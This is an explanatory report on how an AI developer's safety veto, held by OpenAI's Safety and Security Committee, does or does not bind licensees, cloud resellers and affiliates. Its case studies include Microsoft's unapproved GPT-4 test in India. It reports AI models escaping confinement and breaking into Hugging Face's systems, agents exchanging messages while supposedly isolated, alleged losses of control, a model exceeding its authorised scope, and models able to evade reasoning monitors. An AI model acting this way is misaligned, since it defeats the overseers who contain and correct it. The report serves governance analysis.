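# Safety vetoes and the deployment of AI models by partners, licensees and affiliates

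## What a safety veto is, and how another company comes to run a model

A safety veto is a committee's power to stop or delay the release of an AI model on safety grounds, and its decision binds management. Executives at an AI developer ordinarily decide when a model is fit to sell, and they answer to investors and customers who want it soon. A veto moves part of that decision to people with less to gain from an early launch. But the veto is a power inside one organisation, and developers also license models to other firms, sell them through cloud companies, and can place them in subsidiaries or joint ventures. Some of those firms may have no duty to obey when the committee refuses a release.

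OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the main case because its documents are the most public. Since October 2025 it has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board holds the veto. It is led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models, sells them from its own cloud, and owned roughly 27 percent of the Group when the new structure took effect. Its stake was about 25 percent in June 2026, according to its annual report, and 24 percent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft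 recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

### Where a veto gets its force

A committee with a safety veto can make management delay a release, whereas management can ignore an advisory panel's warnings. The SSC acquired this power in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that the SSC and the full board can delay a launch until safety concerns are addressed. A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's role a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or California memorandum, the SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore refuse a release on its own judgment,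 even if staff followed the procedure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power.

Kolter described the power more mildly to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, saying that the four members can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether they had ever halted a release. He later testified, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had slowed other releases, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found the testimony encouraging but noted that it gave little detail about when and why the committee had acted. The SSC has evidently used its power,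 but on Kolter's account management has never resisted, so it is unclear what would happen if it did.

Two legal ideas limit a safety veto. First, each company is a separate legal person that owns its own property, signs its own contracts and is liable for its own debts, even when another company owns all its shares. Second, a board committee draws its authority from the governing documents of the company whose board it serves. It can instruct that company's officers, but has no automatic right to instruct those of any other company, including a subsidiary.

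For example, after OpenAI's restructuring, the SSC sits in the Foundation, while the Group develops and sells the models. The California memorandum therefore provides for a contract between the two that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. That contract would be largely unnecessary if a parent's committee could automatically command a subsidiary. The Foundation can also appoint and remove the Group's directors, but this control is indirect, since it must replace the directors and then rely on their successors to act. The contract is unpublished, and Not For Private Gain complains that outsiders therefore cannot tell what the SSC's approval right amounts to in practice.

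The other idea is that a contract binds only those who agree to it. The memorandum, for example, binds only the attorney general and the nonprofit. Even OpenAI Group is not a party, so California's assurances about the Group depend on the nonprofit's promises and its control of the Group. Microsoft did not sign either, so it owes California nothing under the memorandum, and a contract between the nonprofit and the Group cannot impose a duty on Microsoft. A developer that wants its committee's decisions to hold at another company has to persuade that company to agree to this in a contract. It may also want a flow-down term, which requires the partner to impose the same duty on its own customers or sublicensees. A statute, however, can bind companies that never consented to it.

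### Four channels

Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to chosen customers or inside a company. The definition includes internal use because that can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had played any part in the decisions that led to this. A power to halt releases may therefore not cover much of a developer's internal use of its models, and a partner that runs a model on its own premises makes the same kind of internal decisions.

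To deploy a model, a company needs access to its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers and software can run the model without the developer's help. Another company can come to run a model through four channels, which differ mostly in where that copy is kept and who has authority over the people who manage it.

An intellectual-property licence is contractual permission to use what the developer owns. Some licences only allow the licensee to send requests to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer can end the service by refusing those requests. Microsoft's licence is much wider. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that Microsoft has rights to the model weights and the code that runs them. Under an amendment Microsoft announced in April 2026, the licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft tells its customers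 that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure cloud, that the models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and that OpenAI cannot see what customers type. If that description is accurate, shutting down OpenAI's own servers would not by itself stop the copies on Azure.

In cloud resale, a cloud company sells access to a developer's model on its own platform. Microsoft does this, and on 28 April 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began competing with it by offering OpenAI's frontier models to a limited group of customers through its Bedrock service (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026). Bedrock uses a separate deployment account for each developer in each region. AWS says the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts and developers have no access to them. In its customer guide, OpenAI leaves model access, routing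 and operational controls to AWS. OpenAI says AWS also handles authentication, procurement and billing, so a business could use an OpenAI model without dealing with OpenAI.

Not every model on a cloud company's platform works like this. According to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum, the arrangement is reversed for Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Microsoft supplies the platform and bills the customer, while Anthropic hosts and runs the model. A forum answer is weak evidence for the details, but if it is right, a customer could buy Claude and an OpenAI model from the same Microsoft catalogue, and of the two developers, only Anthropic could switch off its model. Responsibility to the customer can also be divided. For some models in its catalogue, Microsoft provides the hosting and the connection, but the model's own licence terms still govern the customer's use.

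A subsidiary is an affiliate that another company controls, usually through a majority of votes or the right to appoint directors. The size of a shareholding can be a poor guide to control. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group, slightly less than Microsoft, but it controls the Group because it alone holds the special voting rights. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, called oversight by a minority stakeholder unusual. Microsoft has no such rights and accounts for OpenAI by the equity method, the usual treatment when an investor has influence but not control. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI is a subsidiary of the other. In a subsidiary, local managers may well hold the weights and run the service, but the parent can replace the directors they answer to.

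A joint venture is a company or project that two or more firms own, and no single firm need control it. Almost everything about it depends on the founding agreement. If two firms own a venture equally and it holds its own copy of the weights, the developer may need its partner's consent to withdraw the model, because a refusal by the developer's committee binds only the developer. There is little public evidence on OpenAI and joint ventures. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that it could now develop some products jointly with third parties. This shows only that OpenAI is permitted to do so, and two firms can build a product together without forming a company to own it.

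| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who operates the service | Who deals with the customer | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence that includes the weights | The licensee, as well as the developer | The licensee | The licensee | The licensee, for its own copy |
| Cloud resale | The cloud company, or only the developer where the developer does the hosting | Whichever of them hosts the model | Mainly the cloud company | Whichever of them hosts the model |
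| Subsidiary | The subsidiary or another company in the group | Usually the subsidiary | Usually the subsidiary | The subsidiary's managers, under directors whom the parent can replace |
| Joint venture | Whichever company the agreement names | The venture or one of its owners | The venture or one of its owners | Depends on the agreement; possibly only the owners together |

The last column concerns practical ability, which is different from a legal right. A cloud company may be able to turn a model off in minutes but owe its customers months of notice. A developer may have a contractual right to demand a model's withdrawal but be able to carry it out only by asking the company that runs the computers.

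### Overriding a veto, and deploying where it does not apply

If the SSC halts a model and OpenAI Group's executives release it anyway, they have overridden the veto. As the California memorandum describes the contract between the Group and the OpenAI Foundation, this would be a breach, and the Foundation would be entitled to go to court or dismiss the Group's directors. It is uncertain whether the Foundation would do either. According to Not For Private Gain, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sits on the Group's board, so most of them would have to act against themselves.

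Now suppose the executives obey, but a licensee that already has the weights offers the same model to its own customers. Nobody has overridden the committee, since OpenAI Group stopped when the committee told it to. The licensee has broken no promise either, unless it had agreed to follow the committee's decisions.

This second case does not require bad faith either. The licensee may have run its own tests and reached a different judgment about the risk, or it may be using rights that it paid for years earlier. Microsoft's licence, for example, covers models through 2032, so Microsoft acquired rights to models that nobody had trained, and no committee could have reviewed, when the companies signed. Whether those rights extend to a model that the SSC has halted depends on an agreement that is largely unpublished.

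A more independent committee and a contract that a court will enforce could help stop executives from overriding a veto, but neither would affect a partner outside the veto's scope. For that, the developer would have to obtain a new promise from the partner or withhold the weights from the start, or a legislature would have to impose the duty.

People disagree about how serious the gap is. Some argue that the veto protects the public much less than it appears to, because a partner with a licence and a copy of the weights can deploy a model that the developer's reviewers have not approved. Others hold that stopping a model at its source is enough, because partners depend on the developer for each new model. Still others would make the company that deploys a model responsible for its safety, whatever the developer's committee decided.

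## The view that a partner can deploy what the developer's reviewers have not approved

People who find the gap worrying can point to a test in late 2022, when Microsoft let members of the public in India use OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 through the Bing search engine. The two companies had a joint body to review such models before release, and by most accounts it had not approved the test. OpenAI's directors apparently heard about the test by accident. This is the best-documented case of a partner going ahead without approval, though much of the evidence is insiders' recollections reported by journalists, and some details conflict.

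### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the joint body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI established the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need thorough pre-release safety reviews long before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a review, and the DSB was to review any model that reached one before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment ordinarily means use in a product built on the model, so the DSB's remit seems to have covered Microsoft's products as well as OpenAI's own launches.

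For each review, staff documented in detail how the companies had looked for, measured and reduced risks. They drew on Microsoft's internal responsible AI standard and OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. Some of the evidence came from adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and outside evaluators contributed where the companies thought it appropriate. Each review also examined what the model could do. Microsoft alone then reviewed the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect.

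Microsoft's description omits the details that would matter most in a dispute: who sat on the DSB, how the members reached a decision, and what would happen if one company went ahead without the other's agreement. Microsoft also did not make clear whether it had accepted a duty to wait for approval or only the weaker duty to submit a model for review. The reporting on the DSB refers to approvals, however, so its members evidently gave or withheld them in practice.

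Microsoft named GPT-4 among the models that had been through the process, so GPT-4 was capable enough to need a review, at least by the thresholds in force when the DSB considered it. The trial put the model in a Microsoft product that ordinary people were using, and it is hard to see how "downstream deployment" could exclude that, though Microsoft could perhaps have argued that a small trial is not a release.

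### The test in India

The first public evidence came from users' complaints. In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to signs that Microsoft had tested an earlier version in India. Al-Sibai reported in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* that the trial had run into serious problems by late November 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described a public test of a chatbot called "Sidney". Its faults resembled those that new users were then finding in Bing's chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations.

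These complaints showed that Microsoft had run a public test, but not which model it had used. In 2025 *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey identified the model as GPT-4 in an excerpt from a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the excerpt, Microsoft ran the test without the joint committee's approval and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board.

A longer investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, appeared in the *New Yorker* in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes the memos by OpenAI staff that they obtained, and Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) adds that they conducted more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft bypassed the DSB and ran the test against OpenAI's advice,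 without the Indian users knowing that they were trying GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, took the investigation to confirm an anecdote that was already circulating. He attributed the test to "someone at Microsoft", and it is unclear how senior the people who authorised it were.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam dates the reversal to the weeks after the *New Yorker* investigation, but that date is doubtful and may be too late. The admission is credible because it went against Microsoft's interest. According to Madhyamam, though, Microsoft confirmed only which model it had used. The claim that the DSB had not approved the test still rests on Hagey and the *New Yorker*, who may have spoken to many of the same people.

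An outsider could have learned little about the episode from the companies' official accounts. When Microsoft set out its safety policies in October 2023, almost a year after the test, it used Bing's chatbot as its example of careful practice. Its account of the launch described the testing before a "limited release preview" but did not mention India. The DSB had reviewed GPT-4, but a reader would naturally have assumed that it did so before any member of the public used the model.

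### Who knew at OpenAI

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft against it, but that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if OpenAI objected to a proposed test and Microsoft ran it without telling OpenAI. Or Madhyamam may have confused the test with Bing's public launch a few months later, which OpenAI reportedly warned against.

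What Altman himself knew is uncertain for the same reason. In Hagey's account, Altman failed to tell the board, which suggests that he knew before the directors did. The *New Yorker*, as Madhyamam summarises it, describes a board meeting at which Altman did not mention the test. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, heard about it informally after the meeting. Neither summary gives the date of that conversation, so they don't show how long the board went without knowing. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

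Helen Toner, another director at the time, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, within days of the complaints from India, so the board missed a deployment by OpenAI itself in much the same period as it missed Microsoft's. This weakens the argument that the directors did not know about Microsoft's deployment because a partner was running the model, since OpenAI's managers were not telling them about OpenAI's own products either.

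According to the summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

McCauley and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so they had reason to stress his failures of candour. But the fact that matters most for partners, that Microsoft made GPT-4 available to the public in India, does not depend on their accounts.

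### The launch of Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and other technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, to a small but growing group of users. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under its own name until March, so the public first used the model through a partner's product. Microsoft has said it received OpenAI's next-generation model in the summer of 2022, which gave it several months to build on the model before either launch.

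Siasat's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, an agency summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes OpenAI's misgivings. Microsoft launched anyway, then limited users to five turns at a time when long conversations sent the chatbot off course. If the complaints from India were about the same fault, Microsoft had about three months' notice of it. A proper review of the Indian results might have led Microsoft to impose the limit before the launch.

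The *Journal* also reported that only a few teams at Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, and that some researchers complained about the restrictions. But Microsoft needs only one team with the weights to offer a model to the public.

The launch drew far more attention than the Indian test but is weaker evidence. OpenAI advised Microsoft to go slowly, which is not a refusal, and there is no sign that it claimed a right to stop the launch. Microsoft wrote that it tested the model extensively with OpenAI, that a team of experts then tested the chatbot over numerous rounds, and that it released the product in stages so that it could fix problems before more people had access. The DSB may have reviewed GPT-4 before the preview opened, although Microsoft gave no date for the review. If it did, Microsoft followed the agreed process and launched despite OpenAI's doubts.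 A critic might still think the launch was reckless, but Microsoft would not have deployed an unapproved model.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A later disagreement about the DSB emerged in *Musk v. Altman*. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk filed the lawsuit in 2024 against Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California. The evidence about the DSB concerned whether OpenAI had to submit GPT-4 Turbo for review. OpenAI had announced the model, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023.

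Before the board dismissed Altman that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent its independent directors a 52-page memo about his conduct. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jason Kwon was an executive and lawyer there. Sutskever was accusing Altman of misreporting Kwon's view to Murati.

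Sutskever's evidence on this is weak, and the allegation would be poorly supported if the memo were the only source. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said under oath in October 2025 that the screenshots in this section all came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but he now realised that his knowledge was only second-hand.

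Murati's testimony is better evidence, because she was describing one of her own conversations under oath. The court saw her recorded deposition in May 2026. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré does not name the model, but Murati's account matches the section of Sutskever's memo so closely that it was very probably GPT-4 Turbo. Murati is not a neutral witness, because she now runs a rival AI company and, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports, has complained that Altman "undermined" her.

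Her testimony supports a claim about what Altman told her, but it does not establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Sutskever could not establish that either.

The dispute nevertheless exposes a weakness in the DSB's design. A threshold is simple to apply to an entirely new model, but somebody has to decide whether a revised version of an old one needs another review. If a legal opinion from inside OpenAI could settle that question, which models the DSB reviewed depended partly on how one of the companies under review interpreted the rules.

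The dispute does little to support the view that partners are the problem, because the person Murati accused of misdescribing the rules was the developer's own chief executive. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial as it happened, noted that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at such events.

### How far the case supports the view

Microsoft reportedly went ahead with the Indian test without completing a review or getting the DSB's approval. Nobody vetoed the test, and the reports do not show that Microsoft asked for approval and was refused. Microsoft had also helped create the DSB and had agreed to a review, at least in general terms, so the case differs from the usual worry that a safety veto cannot bind a company that never agreed to it.

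Supporters can argue that this makes the case more troubling. If a partner bypassed a process it had helped to design, there is little reason to expect it to defer to a committee in which it has no say. A sceptic can fairly reply that the DSB is a poor test of how a partner would treat a binding contract. As far as outsiders know, Microsoft faced no penalty for skipping the review, and a company that stood to pay damages or lose access to future models might have behaved differently. That reply is persuasive up to a point, but a sceptic who makes it accepts that a partner's agreement to a review is not enough unless the agreement has consequences.

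OpenAI's own controls were also much less developed at the time of the Indian test. The Edge Singapore reported that, under an OpenAI document from after the November 2023 board overhaul, Altman and his team decided on releases and the board could reverse their decisions. The SSC gained its veto only in September 2024. The test therefore cannot show that a partner would defy the SSC, but it does show that even a committee with the strongest possible veto can't act until someone informs it. McCauley heard about the test informally, after a meeting at which the chief executive had not raised it. Once informed, such a committee could have ordered OpenAI's executives to object, but whether Microsoft would have had to comply depends on its licence.

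Inexperience may explain some of what went wrong. According to Lopatto, Toner said in her deposition that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The wrong report about the three enhancements and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo both suggest that people at OpenAI were lax about the DSB's process too. On this reading, the Indian test was a lapse in an immature system, and the companies may have become more careful since. Microsoft now has its own safety framework for powerful models. Better procedures would probably catch a team that skipped a review through carelessness or haste, but they would do less to stop a partner whose executives had considered the developer's objections and decided to proceed.

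The known harm was also modest. Users in India encountered an erratic chatbot, and Microsoft had no finding from the DSB that GPT-4 was dangerous. Microsoft's managers might well have been more cautious if the reviewers had warned them that a model could help someone build a weapon. They might also have disputed the warning, particularly with a competitor about to launch something similar. One test of a search product is very weak evidence of which is more likely.

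The view holds only as a claim about what a partner is able to do. A licensee that holds a model's weights and runs its own service can release the model to the public before the developer's reviewers have approved it, and the developer's directors may not find out until afterwards. Microsoft's admission and the reports that approval was missing are together good evidence that this happened once, but they are not evidence that Microsoft had the right to do it or would do it again after an explicit refusal.

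In 2023, in response to the reports about Bing, commentators on AI safety argued that Microsoft could in principle take one of OpenAI's future base models (a model before the training that teaches it how to behave), finish the training less carefully and release the result. They concluded that evidence of dangerous capabilities would have to persuade both Microsoft and OpenAI to hold back. Some also guessed, from how Bing's chatbot behaved, that Microsoft had done its own training on the model behind it.

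Toner, McCauley and OpenAI's former employees supplied much of the evidence for this view, though they may not hold it themselves. Their main complaint was that Altman had not been candid with them about safety reviews. A more candid chief executive would have resolved that complaint, but Microsoft would still have had the model weights.

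## The view that stopping a model at its source is enough

The more reassuring view is that stopping a model at its source is enough, because a partner can deploy only what the developer has given it. Microsoft could test GPT-4 in India because OpenAI had already supplied the model. If the SSC can stop OpenAI Group from releasing a model, it can presumably also stop the Group from sending the weights to Microsoft or Amazon. One refusal at OpenAI would then keep the model from everyone, even though no partner had promised to obey the committee.

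This argument is attractive because it does not depend on the partner's cooperation. Microsoft's managers could think the SSC far too cautious and still have nothing to sell. But the argument works only if the committee's power over releases also covers deliveries to partners. Under the California memorandum, sending a dangerous model to another company seems to need the SSC's approval, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which actions it counts as matters of "safety and security".

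### Evidence that OpenAI can hold a model back

Kolter's May 2026 testimony about the two formal requests is the best evidence that the SSC itself can delay a model. Not For Private Gain quotes him as adding that the committee's requests for data had caused delays "many other times", so most of its influence seems to come from ordinary questions that managers have to answer before a launch. But in the quoted passage he named no models and did not mention partners. A licensee could already have the weights when the committee postpones a launch, and his testimony does not show whether that had happened.

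OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 fits the argument better. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and had paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

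OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's frontier training, including some of Astra's, after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and promised in its launch announcement that Azure and Bedrock customers would get the model over the following days. The delay appears to have held up the cloud partners as well as OpenAI's own customers, as the argument predicts.

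Later that month OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). It is unclear who at OpenAI made the decision, so the episode cannot count as a use of the veto. Managers may have stopped the model before the SSC had to consider it.

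Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership would normally decide whether to stop a model before the SSC did. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. A partner waiting for a model is in the same position whether managers or the committee stopped it. But the difference matters for judging the veto, because a company that stops a model by choice has not shown that a committee could force it to.

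According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. If no partner had a copy, OpenAI could do that without anyone else's consent.

### The stages of review

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company reviews a model on the way to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account. A model moves from research to internal deployment to external deployment, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move.

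During research, OpenAI relies mainly on confinement because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It keeps frontier models off the internet, behind a sandbox that limits what they can access, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole network. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first.

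In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it behaves. It also installs the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. OpenAI then considers what employees learned from using the model when deciding whether to release it.

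For external deployment, OpenAI adds safety tests and automated attacks on the model's safeguards, and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI accepts that its demands for stronger evidence during training will slow releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

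All this helps the argument, since a model that fails an early review should never reach a partner. But in 日本時事新聞's account, none of the reviews is tied to when a partner receives the weights. External deployment means offering the model widely to people and organisations, and a licensee might need its copy months before that. The account is also vague about the SSC's role. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions and the SSC oversees them, but no step expressly requires the SSC's approval.

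A veto on release also comes too late for some harms. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the allegations are true, refusing to release the models would not have prevented those incidents.

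Even for releases, the argument holds only if the partner receives nothing before the review and runs the model with the safeguards that the reviewers examined, and if nobody discovers a serious risk after delivery.

### Delivery before the review

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and plans to launch it in May. Its partner needs three months to build the model into a search engine, so the developer sends the weights in February. In April the committee sees worrying test results and refuses the release. The developer cancels its launch, but the partner still has a working copy and a nearly finished product. Microsoft's early access to GPT-4 for Bing followed much the same timetable, though that release was not refused.

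OpenAI's published policies do not clearly cover a copy of an unreleased model at Microsoft, because the copy is no longer internal to OpenAI but is not public either. Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework applies to models OpenAI deploys internally, while the newer and narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, largely concerns models it deploys externally.

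The obvious remedy is to treat the delivery as a release, so that the committee reviews the model before the weights leave. That would work, but the reviewers would know less, because OpenAI learns a good deal from its employees' use of a model, and much of that evidence would not exist by February. If the committee waited, the partner would have to start its work later, and a partner that paid for early access would probably object.

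Hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights and runs the model for the partner, avoids most of this difficulty. The partner's engineers can build and test their product while the review continues, and if the committee refuses, the developer cuts off access. The engineers would still be using a model that had not passed its final review, so the developer would need to limit their use of it. But a refusal in April would leave the partner with an unfinished search engine and no model for it.

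### The same weights with different safeguards

A partner can also deploy the model that the committee approved more dangerously without changing its weights. Suppose the committee approves a chatbot with a filter that blocks requests to attack computer networks. The partner connects the same model to software that can run code on customers' systems, and uses its own, weaker filter. The partner's product could then help someone break into a network.

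OpenAI's account of its defences shows how this could happen. 日本時事新聞 lists four kinds of protection, and only the first is part of the model.

| Protection | Where it operates | What happens when a partner takes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, which teaches the model to behave as its developer intends | In the weights | The partner receives it, but could weaken it with further training |
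| Limits on the files, tools and networks the model can reach | On the computers that run the model | The partner sets its own limits |
| Classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests or actions | In software around the model | The partner must install them or build its own |
| Monitoring and investigation | In the operator's records and among its staff | The partner must do the work or share its records |

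Monitoring is particularly hard to transfer. After a release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse, and can connect suspicious activity across several accounts. Microsoft tells Azure customers that OpenAI cannot see what they type. If so, OpenAI could not monitor them this way, and Microsoft would have to find the same patterns in its own records. Both companies might miss an attacker who split the work between their services.

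OpenAI has acknowledged that safety depends on more than the developer. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, the services that host models, the organisations that offer them to users, and the users themselves to secure the systems they control. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must also revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk. Blockport is a secondary source, and it is unclear whether a licensee's integration would count. But the rule would make little sense if approving a model's weights were enough to establish the safety of every product built on them.

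GPT-6 Astra is the most important current example. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders, received Astra first. ChatGPT subscribers and developers using OpenAI's own service were to follow within days.

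It is unclear whether the restriction applies equally on Azure and Bedrock. If OpenAI trained the model to refuse advanced requests, it would refuse them on every platform. But classifiers and customer vetting would not carry over with the model, and on Bedrock OpenAI leaves control of access to AWS. Amazon would have to run equivalent checks, accept OpenAI's list of trusted users, or leave the strongest features off for everyone. Any of these could be safe, but the SSC could not know which it was approving unless its review covered each platform as well as the model.

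Supporters of the argument can reply that the committee is free to refuse delivery to any partner that has not shown its safeguards to be as good as those in the review. This reply is strong on the day of delivery, when the partner wants the model and the developer can still withhold it. It is weaker six months later if the partner has redesigned its product or relaxed its filter to reduce customers' complaints.

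Hosted access does better over time, because the developer's classifiers and monitors can examine every request, whichever company sold the service. But the developer does not control the partner's software, which might take a few lines of harmless-looking code from the model and run them on a machine the developer cannot see. The developer could withdraw access once it recognised the pattern, but it might need the partner's help to recognise it.

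### Risks that appear after delivery

Suppose instead that the committee approves a model in March after careful tests, and the partner launches it in April with every safeguard in place. In June a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets past all the safeguards. The committee can refuse to release the next version, but that does not affect the copy already in use. If the partner runs the model, the partner has to withdraw or repair that copy.

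OpenAI plans for discoveries of this kind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company to continue assessing a model's risks after deployment, using monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. Some of the uncertainty is apparent even at launch. Astra's system card reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though OpenAI found this largely by instructing the models to try. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to break security restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Releasing Astra could have been reasonable given these results, but later evidence could still make the decision look wrong.

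The Hugging Face attack illustrates why reviewers should not be expected to find everything beforehand. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. After the attack in July, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. The monitors that read the models' reasoning had not been running on those evaluations. OpenAI had complete control of the computers involved and still missed the danger for weeks. It would probably have found the same behaviour harder to detect at a partner.

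When Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. His remark applies less strongly to a licence. Unlike thousands of anonymous downloaders, a licensee is known to OpenAI, which can explain the danger to it and may be able to sue. But OpenAI still cannot delete the licensee's copy remotely unless the two companies have built a way to do so.

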